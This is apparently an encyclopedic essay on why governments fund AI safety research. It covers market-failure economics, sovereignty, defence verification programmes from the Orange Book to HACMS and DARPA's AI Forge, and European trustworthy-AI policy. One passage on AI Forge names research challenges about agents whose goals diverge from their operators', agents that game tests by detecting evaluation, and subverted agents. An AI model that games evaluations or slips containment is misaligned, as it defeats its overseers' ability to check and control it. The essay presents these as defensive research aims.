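# Industrial and strategic motives for publicly funded AI safety research

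## Why a government or a firm would pay for AI safety research

AI safety research is meant to stop AI systems from causing harm through failure, misuse, or behaviour that goes against what their users and developers intend. Both governments and companies pay for it. The obvious reason is to protect people from accidents and abuse, but ministries often give economic and strategic reasons too. Businesses may use more AI if they trust it, and a country with dependable systems may be able to export them. An army or a railway cannot use an unpredictable system, and a state that cannot examine foreign technology has to rely on the supplier's claims about it. Spending for these reasons is a form of industrial policy, which is government action to strengthen chosen industries or technologies at home.

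### What counts as safety research

A train camera that recognises signals is a safety-critical system, meaning that its failure can kill, injure or do serious damage. A supplier that wants to install one needs certification, which is a formal decision by an authorised body that the product meets a standard. Inspectors can check conventional software line by line, but a neural network has little they can read, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training to fit examples. Researchers therefore look for other evidence. Some work on robustness, a system's ability to keep working correctly on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs, such as a signal half covered in snow. Others use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property, for instance that no small change in brightness can make it read "stop" as "go".

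A general-purpose model that writes software and answers medical questions poses a different problem, because nobody can list in advance every situation in which it will be used. The main task is alignment, which means making the system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, may help show whether alignment has succeeded. Both the train and the general-purpose model need assurance, which covers measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system can be trusted.

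Funders often ask for "trustworthy", "reliable" or "secure" AI instead of "safe" AI. One likely reason is that railway and aviation engineers already use "safety" to mean preventing physical injury, which does not cover a biased loan decision or a leaked patient file. Another is that customers want reliability and defence ministries want security. People also associate "AI safety" with extreme risks from future systems, an association that some ministers welcome and others avoid. The terms differ in meaning, since a system can be secure against intruders and still pursue the wrong goal. But a programme's name is weak evidence of what its researchers do, since the same British institute has had both "Safety" and "Security" in its name.

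### Benefits that spill over

Suppose a method for testing vision systems in bad weather costs €10 million to develop and would save each of ten manufacturers €3 million, or €30 million in total. A manufacturer that developed it alone would lose €7 million, so none of them does. The savings to the other nine are spillovers, benefits of research that reach people who did not pay for it. The method is close to a public good because many firms can use it at once and its owner would find it hard to exclude any of them. Private firms tend to supply too little of such goods.

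Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, two economists with ties to the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, set out the general argument, Nelson in a 1959 paper and Arrow in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow gave three reasons to expect a market economy to underinvest in research. First, research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Second, the inventor can capture only part of what a result is worth. Third, information has increasing returns in use, because once it exists, supplying it to another user costs almost nothing. Any substantial price therefore shuts out people who would have benefited.

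Arrow saw two obstacles to selling the testing method to the other nine firms. A buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth before having it, and by then has no need to pay. Any buyer can also reproduce it cheaply. Patents help only in part. In Arrow's illustration, one inventor shows through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists heat, and another then examines chemically related metals. The second inventor has used the first discovery without using the metal, and no practical patent law would require payment for that use. Other researchers could similarly build on a finding about why neural networks misread unusual images without paying for it. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose output serves only as an input to further research. He concluded that government or some other body outside the profit-and-loss system would have to finance invention.

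The size of the gap affects which kind of support makes sense. A tax credit lowers the firm's research costs. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes the American credit, introduced in 1981, as an attempt to narrow the gap between social and private returns. In the example above, a credit would have to cover 70 per cent of the cost for any manufacturer to break even, so a grant with open results would be simpler.

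The €3 million can also understate the benefit of safety research, because it counts only costs that fall on the manufacturer. If a failure would injure a bystander, and the law does not make the manufacturer pay in full, part of the benefit of preventing it goes to the bystander rather than to the inventor or the customer.

A national government faces the manufacturer's problem on a larger scale. If four of the ten firms are domestic, €10 million of public money saves them €12 million. If only three are, it saves them €9 million, and a finance ministry that counts only domestic industry should refuse to pay, even though the world would gain a net €20 million.

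Spillovers can raise private spending as well as lower it, because a firm needs researchers of its own to make use of what competitors discover. A concentrated industry also captures more of the benefit of its research, so a single company that owned all ten manufacturers would have paid for the method. Arrow acknowledged this, but argued that a monopolist who already earns good profits gains less from an invention than an inventor who can charge royalties to a competitive industry. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), on American support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public subsidy but supports, on empirical grounds, the presumption that markets alone spend too little.

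In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) later called it simplistic to explain public research purely as a response to market failure, because that leaves out how universities and scientific communities work. He also gave up his early belief that basic researchers pay little attention to applications. He wrote that most modern science belongs to fields defined by practical problems, and he counted computer science among those that seek deep understanding to help solve such problems. A funder who wants safer trains may therefore have good reason to pay for fundamental work on neural networks.

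### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Research can also go unrewarded because customers cannot see what it achieved. George Akerlof (1970) modelled this problem for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*, named after the American slang for bad cars. In his model, car quality varies evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or less. These average 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who declines. The same happens at any price *p*, because the cars on offer average *p*/2 and are worth only 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so no car sells. If owners knew as little as buyers, all the cars could sell, at an average gain of half a unit each.

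Akerlof (2003) recalled in *Writing the “The Market for ‘Lemons’”* that three journals rejected his lemons paper. Referees for one of them objected that farmers and traders sort eggs into grades and sell them without trouble. That is true of eggs, but Akerlof's result depends on the lack of a cheap and credible way of grading, and finding one is still a research problem for many AI systems.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a user study that applies the model to AI tools. Users gain from a good tool, lose from a bad one, pay the same price for both, and often cannot tell them apart beforehand. The experiment varies how much they learn about quality before they choose. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a good inspection system earns a factory €100,000, a bad one costs it €80,000 in missed faults, and both sell for €20,000. If half the systems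 on the market are bad, the average purchase loses €10,000 and a careful factory buys none. A test that identified the good systems would let the factory buy only those and gain €80,000 on each.

Now suppose that research has improved the systems, so that only three in ten are bad. Factories gain an average of €26,000 per purchase, so they buy without a test. Introducing the perfect test would then cut sales by 30% but raise the average gain per system on offer to €56,000. A ministry that measured success by adoption alone would count the test as a failure, even though it made the factories better off.

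Akerlof observed that where buyers judge by the average, an individual seller has a weak incentive to improve quality because the returns go mainly to the whole group of sellers, a spillover through reputation. He named guarantees and brand names among the remedies, and thought that government intervention might in some cases leave everyone better off.

### Technological sovereignty

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to provide or obtain a technology it needs without one-sided dependence on others. *Technology Sovereignty as an Emerging Frame for Innovation Policy* (Edler, Blind et al., 2021) applies the term to technologies that a state, or a federation of states, considers critical for its welfare, competitiveness and ability to act. The state may develop these technologies at home or source them abroad, and the definition explicitly excludes self-sufficiency as the goal. The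 later journal version (Edler, Blind et al., 2023) takes a position between a naive globalism that neglects the risks of collaboration and a near-autarky that neglects the cost of duplicating at home what partners already make.

In *Technology Sovereignty of the EU*, Edler (2024) distinguishes technology sovereignty from ordinary competitiveness. A state may be sovereign without producing a technology if it can buy it from several reliable partners. Even excelling at the technology may not make it sovereign if a supplier could withhold a critical component. Edler also considers secure supply insufficient if the technology's features conflict with the buyer's values. March and Schieferdecker, in a paper with a German research ministry affiliation, likewise define sovereignty in terms of competence and argue that it is compatible with international trade.

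Safety research can supply the people and tools a government needs to find out how AI models bought abroad behave. The government needs them continually, because a supplier's update can change a model's behaviour after the purchase. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), written by two Accenture employees in a personal capacity, describes sovereignty as a matter of degree that requires a lasting capacity to audit and adapt models. In its formal model, a planner chooses a level of international openness *O* between 0 and 1. The benefits grow as *g* ln(1 + *kO*), so each further step adds less, while the harm from exposure to foreign pressure grows as *pO*, by the same amount with every step. The planner weights the benefits and the harm, and complete closure is best only if even the first step of openness does more harm than good under those weights. The planner sets the parameters, so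 the model clarifies the choice without settling it for any country.

### Four motives and the public's protection

The **adoption** motive is the idea that research leads people to trust AI, and that trust leads them to use it. The British government has relied on this idea, describing alignment as a way to remove a barrier to adoption. Both steps can fail. People may come to trust a product through habit or advertising, without any research, and firms may hold back because of cost or missing skills. As in the factory example, good research also sometimes gives buyers reason to use less.

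A funder that seeks **market advantage** expects research to yield a product that sells or a standard that suits its own firms. A manufacturer that can certify its system may enter markets that are closed to competitors. This motive is in tension with the public-good argument, because foreign rivals can also use open results, while keeping results closed removes most of the spillovers that justified public money. A programme can try to combine the two approaches by publishing its methods and keeping its tools proprietary, but the division between them then needs monitoring.

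**Critical use** is the most direct of the four motives. An operator in defence or transport cannot deploy a system without evidence that it works, so research that supplies this evidence makes deployment possible. The industrial members of Confiance.ai, a French research programme, needed such evidence. Success is also fairly easy to observe, because the system either enters service or does not. However, an authority under pressure can relax the requirement for evidence, and then the operator no longer needs the research.

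A government with a **sovereignty** motive funds research so that its own country has the skills to test or build a technology. Testing costs far less than building a leading model, but it depends on access, and a foreign developer may refuse to let outsiders examine its model closely.

Documents that give these motives usually also cite protecting the public, and all of these aims often justify the same research. They diverge when researchers find that a system is too dangerous to use. A funder concerned with protection would count that finding as a success even if nothing is ever sold, while one concerned with adoption or exports would at best accept it as a setback for the sake of later sales. The aims also differ in whom they are meant to benefit, since protection extends to people who never buy or use AI.

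### What a stated motive is worth as evidence

It is easy to state a reason in a strategy document, and officials who have to win over a finance ministry, a parliament and industrial partners can give each one a reason it likes. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays from a research group critical of the large technology companies, accuses governments of hiding aims of competitiveness and geopolitical leverage behind thinly defined talk of "AI for social good". Conversely, an official worried about dangerous models might cite economic growth because that argument gets the budget.

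Public bodies can give different reasons for choosing the same software. Sarkar (2026), in *Searching for European Alternatives*, collected 22 occasions between 2005 and 2025 on which European public bodies moved, or resolved to move, away from dominant software. Before 2020 they mostly cited cost and dependence on a single vendor; afterwards they mostly cited digital sovereignty. Yet South Tyrol in 2013 and the Danish digital ministry in 2025 both chose LibreOffice, a free office package, the first to save money and the second for sovereignty. Some later decisions did differ in substance, because they also included investment in domestic firms or state-owned alternatives, which the early ones rarely did. Sarkar chose the cases for variety rather than as a statistical sample, so they illustrate these patterns but cannot show how common they are.

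A funder's budget shows its motives more reliably than its stated aims do. If a government says it wants independent testing but gives nearly all the money to domestic product development, product development is its priority. Selection criteria are also evidence of motive. Adam Jaffe, an economist who studied the American government's Advanced Technology Program, recommended that such programmes look for projects with a large "spillover gap" between social and private returns. The project in the earlier example would rank high, because its private return is minus 70 per cent and its social return is plus 200 per cent. A funder who prefers projects with strong sales forecasts has a different aim, and may be paying for research that firms would have done anyway.

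It also helps to know who makes the decisions. One essay in the AI Now Institute collection describes how an American programme for small-business research brought venture capitalists into decisions about which firms received state money. Another warns that the British AI Safety Institute could end up providing voluntary services to large incumbent companies. Industry representation alone proves little, since much of the expertise is in industry, but a board made up only of prospective sellers is likely to favour work that helps them sell. Ownership of the results may be the most telling sign. A funder will publish the results if it wants the widest benefit, but will keep at least some back if it wants an advantage over competitors, though security can be an honest reason for secrecy.

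Even when a funder's motive is well documented, it is not enough to establish what research the money paid for or what resulted from it. Suppose that a ministry announces a programme to promote exports of medical devices and pays a university for basic research on interpretability, and that a foreign regulator later uses the method to keep a faulty device off the market. Fundamental research funded for commercial reasons would then have protected patients abroad and lost someone a sale. An evaluator who checked only the export figures would miss the benefit to patients. Arrow described the difficulties of calculating the returns to research, even after the fact, as "formidable though possibly not insuperable".

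## Defence funding for dependable software and AI since the 1970s

In the 1970s, American defence and intelligence agencies began to pay for mathematical proofs about software. They wanted to run critical systems but could not do so safely without evidence that they were dependable. The same motive has since led the agencies to fund research on explaining, testing and controlling AI.

### Proving that a computer keeps secrets

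MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the American military's concern with computer security to the time when several people could first share a machine through separate terminals. Earlier computers had run one user's program after another. On a shared machine, one person's secret file might sit in the same memory as another person's unclassified program. Teams that tried to break into shared systems always seemed to succeed, even after expensive repairs. In 1972 a panel advising the Air Force estimated that the lack of a secure shared system cost the service $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research programme.

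Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned the panel, thought that break-in tests could never show that a system was secure, since it might pass only because the attackers lacked skill. He wanted a mathematical definition of security and a proof that the software met it. To keep the proof manageable, designers would put the security functions into a small core, the security kernel, and route every request to read or write data through it.

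David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation working for the Air Force, supplied the definition that became standard. Give unclassified files level 0, confidential files 1, secret files 2 and top-secret files 3, and give every program a level *L* on the same scale, according to the clearance of its user. In simplified form, the model then has two rules:

- A program *p* may read a file *a* only if *L*(*p*) ≥ *L*(*a*).
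- A program that is reading file *a* may write to file *b* only if *L*(*b*) ≥ *L*(*a*).

The second rule guards against a program that does a useful job while secretly copying data. Such a program could read a top-secret file for a cleared user, but it could not write the contents into an unclassified one. Bell and LaPadula also showed that security in this sense is inductive. If the system starts in a secure state and every permitted step keeps it in one, it can never reach an insecure state. A verifier can therefore check each kind of step once, without considering every possible history of the machine.

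Both rules concern only who can learn what, so a kernel that corrupted every weapon range in its files would still satisfy them. Researchers at Mitre also modelled integrity, the prevention of unauthorised changes to data, but military sponsors never gave it the same prominence as secrecy, unlike banks, which put integrity first.

Even secrecy was hard to define. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary system that answered any request by lowering every file and user to the lowest security level. Anyone could then read everything, yet McLean claimed Bell and LaPadula's theorem held for it. Specialists disputed whether this refuted the model. Real machines also leaked in ways the rules did not cover. For instance, while one program reads a file, the system may stop other programs from changing it, so a top-secret program can signal to an uncleared one by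 choosing when to read. Engineers could slow such leaks but not eliminate them.

MacKenzie later told this history at greater length in his book *Mechanizing Proof*. *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, a 2002 review of the book in Times Higher Education, describes how money from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, reached program verification just as the field's usual funding was running out. The agency wanted proof that its systems would never leak information. Reflecting that aim, Richard Feiertag of SRI International, a Californian research institute with several government grants, built a tool that helped find hidden leaks by tracing how information flowed between the variables in a specification. But SRI also relied on the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, a program for automating proofs that has no special connection to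 secrecy. The sponsor's interest thus influenced the properties that researchers proved more than the underlying mathematics.

### A market that failed to appear

The proofs were slow to produce. SRI wrote a 400-page specification for an operating system that it hoped to prove secure, but after seven years its researchers joked that the "P" in the project's name might stand for "potentially" instead of "provably". A group in Los Angeles stopped after verifying 35 to 40 per cent of a kernel. Users of Gypsy, a verification tool from the University of Texas, finished a communications program of more than 4,000 lines, at a rate of two to six lines per specialist per working day. At that rate, one specialist would need 670 to 2,000 working days for 4,000 lines. Fewer than 200 people had the skills to do this work.

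The Department of Defense therefore asked for less in its 1985 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book. The highest grade, A1, required a proof that a system's design satisfied a security model, but not that the code followed the design. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who wrote the theorem prover, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI defended it, arguing that a proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong, and that a manufacturer would be several versions ahead by the time anyone had verified a whole system.

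Secrecy also affected who could use the tools. Stephen Walker, who directed computer security policy at the Pentagon, wanted firms to build secure systems as ordinary commercial products and a government centre to evaluate them openly. The centre was created, but inside the NSA. The centre made developers of approved verification tools convert them to run on Multics, a large shared computer system, just as the rest of the world was moving to stand-alone machines. The approved tools also became subject to export controls. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Walker complained to the NSA's management that its staff were killing technologies they should have promoted.

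Few customers bought verified systems. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn the A1 grade, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. The Digital Equipment Corporation built a security kernel for its VAX computers and tested it successfully with outside users. Its developers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 grade, although they had never completed the formal specification. The company cancelled the project because the manager responsible thought the market was too small. Export controls would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. Evaluation took years, so a verified product was expensive and out of date by the time it went on sale, which reduced demand and raised the price further. Government buyers also weakened demand by writing strict security requirements into their requests for proposals and later waiving them. Although the state needed secure systems,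 its purchasing was too inconsistent to sustain an industry.

The NSA later relaxed some of its secrecy. It paid the British firm Praxis and an American partner to build Tokeneer, an access control system, as a demonstration of highly dependable software. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *NSA Posts Secrets to Writing Secure Code* (2008), Praxis then published the code, specifications and proofs with the agency's approval. Anyone could now study a complete worked example, though one would have been little use to developers in the 1980s without freely available tools.

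### DARPA's helicopter and quadcopter

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, made a far more successful attempt in the 2010s. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme aimed to build vehicle software that a remote attacker could not take over. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) give several reasons why the time was right, including faster automated reasoning. On a 2011 computer, the best 2002 program for a basic class of logical problems took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, while the best 2011 program took 40 seconds.

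Another was that two pieces of verified software had been finished. CompCert, from the French research institute INRIA, translates C programs into machine instructions and comes with a proof that the translation preserves their meaning. The seL4 microkernel, from the Australian research organisation NICTA, is the innermost part of an operating system. Its 10,000 lines of code took two person-years to design and write. The proof that the code meets its specification took another 11 person-years and is 480,000 lines long. Assuming 220 working days a year, that is about four lines of verified code per person per day, close to the pace Gypsy's users had managed three decades earlier. The difference was that seL4 was fast enough for practical use.

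HACMS researchers worked on a small open-source quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots but can also fly without them. A red team of professional testers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to documents and source code. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, stop it responding to its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves.

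The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software and proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software never reads or writes memory it should not touch, which rules out a large family of attacks.
- The aircraft discards any message that is malformed or that lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually reaches the motor controller.

An enemy can still jam the radio, so the third property does not guarantee that every message arrives. The red team had another six weeks with the new version and failed to break in.

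In the second phase, the researchers gave the attackers a better starting position. They used seL4 to split one of the quadcopter's computers into two sections, one for the verified critical code and one for an unverified camera application running on Linux. Boeing arranged the helicopter's software similarly. The red team received full administrator rights in the Linux section and destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of that section or disturb the flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. A third phase added a verified monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a set area even if other software fails or a maintenance worker installs malicious code.

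These results are impressive, but Schell's objection to break-in tests applies to them too, because six weeks without success could reflect the limits of the team. The proofs are stronger evidence, but they depend on assumptions. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and left out attacks that need physical access. Fisher and colleagues also describe how a tool that tests compilers with random programs found bugs even in CompCert, in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. Someone still has to judge whether the assumptions match the machine. Penguin Random House summarises the conclusion of *Mechanizing Proof* similarly, saying that mechanised proof does not remove the need to trust collective human judgement.

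### No written specification of a pedestrian

In all of this work, researchers compared a program with a written statement of what it should do. The statement for seL4 is long. CompCert's is short because it requires the compiled program to behave as the source program does. For a vision system that brakes for pedestrians, the statement would have to say that for every image *x*, if *x* shows a pedestrian, the system answers "pedestrian". But nobody can define, in terms of pixel values, what it is for an image to show a pedestrian, since people vary in shape, clothing and posture and may be partly hidden by cars. Because developers cannot write this rule, they train a network on labelled examples, which cover only a tiny share of the images that the camera will capture.

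Researchers can still prove narrower, precise statements about robustness. For example, given a photograph *x*₀ that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and a small number ε, a verifier may be able to show that the network gives the same answer for every image in which each pixel differs from *x*₀ by at most ε. That covers more images than anyone could test. But the proof does not cover photographs of other pedestrians, and it may not cover the same pedestrian moved slightly to the left, because that can change many pixels by more than ε.

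A second option is to leave the network unverified and restrict what it can do. The monitor on the HACMS aircraft needs only a position and a boundary, which engineers can specify. A similar monitor could keep a learned controller away from a forbidden area without data on what the controller has recognised, but it could not make the controller detect a person inside the permitted area.

The desired behaviour of a general-purpose model is even harder to write down. DARPA's research agenda *AI Forge* (2026) describes many AI failures as failures of intent rather than ordinary software bugs. Either the training objective misstates what people want, or the model learns something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. Proving that the software carries out its training objective correctly would not reveal either problem.

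### Explanations, guarantees and attacks

DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, explained the military need in *XAI* (2022), saying that autonomous systems would be less effective as long as they could not explain their decisions to the people using them. Gunning's briefing for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), listed what a user wants to know, including why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, and how to correct an error.

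In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha divide the programme's technical work into learning models that are easier to explain, designing ways to present the explanations, and understanding what makes an explanation psychologically effective. They wanted users to trust a system appropriately, which in some cases means trusting it less. In the programme's user studies, explanations helped most when a task was hard or the system was wrong, but the effort of reading them could slow people down. In 2026 DARPA was still warning that automated explanations could be fluent but unfaithful, and that many existing methods showed only which features correlated with an output, not what caused it.

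Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in 2017, extended the HACMS approach to vehicles and other machines with learned components. Commanders needed grounds for relying on a machine whose behaviour might change as it learned, so researchers had to find ways to keep the evidence of its safety up to date while it was in use. One team worked on a neural network that used camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft, with separate monitors that could switch to a safe fallback. Researchers also produced tools for proving limited properties of neural networks. Both lines of work worked around the lack of a specification for the learned components.

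GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, followed in 2019. Enemies have strong reason to mislead military sensors, and researchers had already shown that small, deliberate changes to an image could make a network misread it. The programme funded research into whether defences could work against broad classes of such attacks instead of one at a time. It did not produce a general guarantee of robustness, and its most visible results were public testing tools. It supported IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, open software that developers in any industry can use to test their models, and a shared platform for comparing defences.

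The more recent AI Quantified programme seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do and when it will fail. Benchmark scores show a commander how often a model succeeded on past examples, and the programme studies when those scores justify a conclusion about a new task. DARPA (2024) lists AI Quantified with Assured Autonomy among the programmes that use formal methods. SABER, which DARPA announced in 2025, is meant to give the Pentagon a permanent red team to test AI-enabled battlefield systems by attacking them, because laboratory results may not hold for a complete system in the field. The two programmes are complementary because a guarantee covers only the conditions in its assumptions, and a red team can look for attacks outside them.

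### The 2025 Action Plan and AI Forge

The Trump administration made this line of research national policy in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. The plan opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits (annotated edition in CNAS, *Noteworthy*, 2025). Its item on interpretability, control and robustness acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output. According to Breaking Defense, the plan says this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other fields "where lives are at stake".

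The plan directed DARPA to lead a research programme on all three topics with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. It also called for the Pentagon and other departments to organise "AI hackathons", where outsiders look for weaknesses in AI systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treats the research item as a response to a national security risk. In a response published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, its researcher Joe O'Brien welcomed it and asked for work on problems that industry neglects, such as interactions between several AI agents.

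The resulting programme is AI Forge. In January 2026 its organisers brought eight leading AI companies together with the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The research agenda followed in June, with 15 challenges that DARPA intends to revise every six months. DARPA planned university-led projects lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. Universities had until 22 June to describe what they could contribute, and DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses. The organisers looked beyond the usual military contractors, and a version of the call, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read.

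In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's online forum, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the first funding round has closed and a schedule for the next will follow. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, another page on the forum, lists AI assurance as a fourth research area alongside the original three.

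Several of the challenges are central to AI safety research. One is to build models that recognise the limits of their own competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. Another is to build secure enclosures for AI agents, on the assumption that an agent's goals may differ from its operator's. A third is to design tests that an agent cannot game by detecting that it is being tested. The agenda also covers groups of agents in which an enemy has subverted one member, which is close to what O'Brien requested.

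DARPA justifies public funding with an argument much like Arrow's. It says that military users need systems that meet strict certification standards and work with old equipment in life-or-death situations, and that private firms neglect these problems because they offer no immediate commercial payoff. This argument is persuasive for tasks such as stopping an agent from carrying data between classification levels, but weaker for building agents that ask before acting, which hospitals and banks would also want. The agencies also want AI to be adopted faster. One founding principle on NSF's *AI Forge* page is that early shared research can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies.

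The military purpose is clearest in a challenge about systems that keep learning from new data while in use. An enemy could gradually corrupt such a system by feeding it misleading data. DARPA acknowledges this danger but assumes that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make continual learning secure. A funder concerned only with preventing harm might first have asked whether the military should use such systems at all.

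### What reached civilian use

Supporters of defence research often expect it to make civilian technology safer, and HACMS offers the best evidence for this. Its researchers published the quadcopter's code under an open licence. DARPA also reports that the programme's tools are publicly available and have passed to parts of the government and to defence and commercial firms. This is the agency's account of its own success, though anyone can check that the code is public. The helicopter work was less open because only Boeing's engineers had access to the Little Bird, according to Fisher's *DARPA's HACMS Program*. They applied to it the methods that the wider group had developed on the quadcopter.

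Defence also benefited from civilian research. Civilian research institutes had built seL4 and CompCert before HACMS began, which helped persuade DARPA that the programme could work. DARPA paid to adapt and demonstrate the technology, which others might not have done, but did not invent it.

The programme's managers hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs of correctness, and that suppliers would then use their new skills to make safer civilian devices, such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. The Orange Book had relied on a similar plan, which failed when buyers waived their own requirements. A medical manufacturer today has some advantages over the firms of the 1980s, because the basic tools are free and it can use them without buying a whole military operating system. But it still has to find people who can write the proofs, and Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of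 fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide.

AI Forge may turn out to be fairly open. In its summary, *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, the consultancy EverGlade expects participants to share intellectual property within the forum, preferably under open-source licences. But open-source licensing is only a preference, and sharing among members would leave out any hospital or foreign university that had not joined.

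### Whether reliable military AI reduces harm

Making military AI more reliable also makes it easier to deploy. DARPA presents this as the purpose, since it wants decision-makers to deploy advanced AI "with justified confidence". An opponent of autonomous weapons could object that the research removes a practical obstacle to their spread. Suppose an autonomous system fails dangerously on one mission in 1,000 and the military sends it on 1,000 missions a year, giving one expected failure a year. If research halves the failure rate and commanders respond by tripling the number of missions, the expected number rises to 1.5. These figures exclude cases where a weapon works as its operator intends but kills people the operator should not have attacked.

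The usual reply is that armed forces will deploy AI anyway. If the military would have flown 3,000 missions with the unreliable system, the research cuts the expected failures from 3 to 1.5. Good tests can also show that a system is not ready, and a commander who can stop a malfunctioning weapon is better able to prevent an accident. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a lack of evidence for the system's reliability would have kept it out of service.

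The history of secure computing gives some support to the reply. When verified systems were late and expensive, the American government kept using computers for sensitive work and bought cheaper, less secure ones. But this history also weakens the claim that better tests will keep bad systems out of use, because officials waived the Orange Book's requirements even though they already had a detailed standard for judging what they bought.

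## Trustworthy AI as a European selling point since 2018

The European Union (EU) can set legal requirements for any product sold to its roughly 450 million people, whereas officials who bought computers for the American military could waive their own security requirements. Since 2018, European politicians have argued that strict rules, and the research behind them, would also help European firms sell AI. They wanted such an argument because Europe was behind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, put 2016 investment in AI at about €3.2 billion in Europe, €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. Europe was unlikely to outspend its rivals, but it might offer AI that customers trusted more.

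### From data protection to a quality mark

Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, made an early version of the argument in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a national strategy requested by the French prime minister. He argued that Europe did not necessarily need a Google of its own, and described its high standards for protecting individuals as "strategic opportunities" in the global race. His example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was about to apply to any firm that handled Europeans' personal data, wherever the firm had its headquarters. If the law had existed 20 years earlier, he thought, Facebook, Amazon and Google would have found it harder to enter the European market, and local competitors would have had time to develop. This argument relies on the rules slowing down foreign firms, so it could hold even if they did not improve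 European products.

Villani also wanted research that would improve the products. He suggested certificates to help French AI firms attract buyers, and a wider remit for the national measurement laboratory to include developing tests for AI. He listed validation and certification among the strategic research themes. Since French researchers excelled at proving programs correct, as the CompCert team had shown, he expected major advances if they worked with AI specialists.

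The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) stated the commercial aim more plainly: "AI made in Germany" should become a "globally recognised quality mark". *The German federal government's AI strategy*, by the government-backed expert forum Plattform Lernende Systeme, linked the mark to regaining ground lost to foreign competitors. The phrase recalls "Made in Germany", which exporters began stamping on their goods after an 1887 British law meant to warn customers off foreign products. Buyers came to see the stamp as a sign of quality only after long experience with the goods.

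In *AI – a brand for Germany*, the German Federal Government planned to spend about €3 billion by 2025, chiefly on research, and it later raised the sum to €5 billion. It also wanted German firms to help write technical standards, on the principle that "those who set the standards determine the market". The public consultation had exposed a lasting disagreement between respondents who feared that stricter regulation would deter investment and others who asked for rules against opaque decisions by AI. In its 2020 update, the government still described responsible AI as a trademark of "AI Made in Europe".

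The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts, who published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The group called for AI that was lawful, ethical and robust, set seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety and transparency, and presented trustworthy AI as a key to "responsible competitiveness". Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the Commission, said at the launch that ethical AI could become "a competitive advantage for Europe", according to the news report *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019). The group's second task was to advise on Europe's competitiveness in AI, research priorities and a network of research centres, according to *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin advocacy organisation.

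In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. He thought industry had invented the term as a marketing story to develop future markets, but he still judged the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 turned the argument into a plan for legislation. It proposed an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning investment and research, and an "ecosystem of trust", meaning regulation, and named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI. A survey of European firms that Ipsos carried out for the Commission, published later that year, only partly supports this claim about trust. The obstacles firms mentioned most often were finding skilled staff (57 per cent) and the cost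 of adoption (52 per cent), while 33 per cent mentioned liability for damage, which regulation could clarify.

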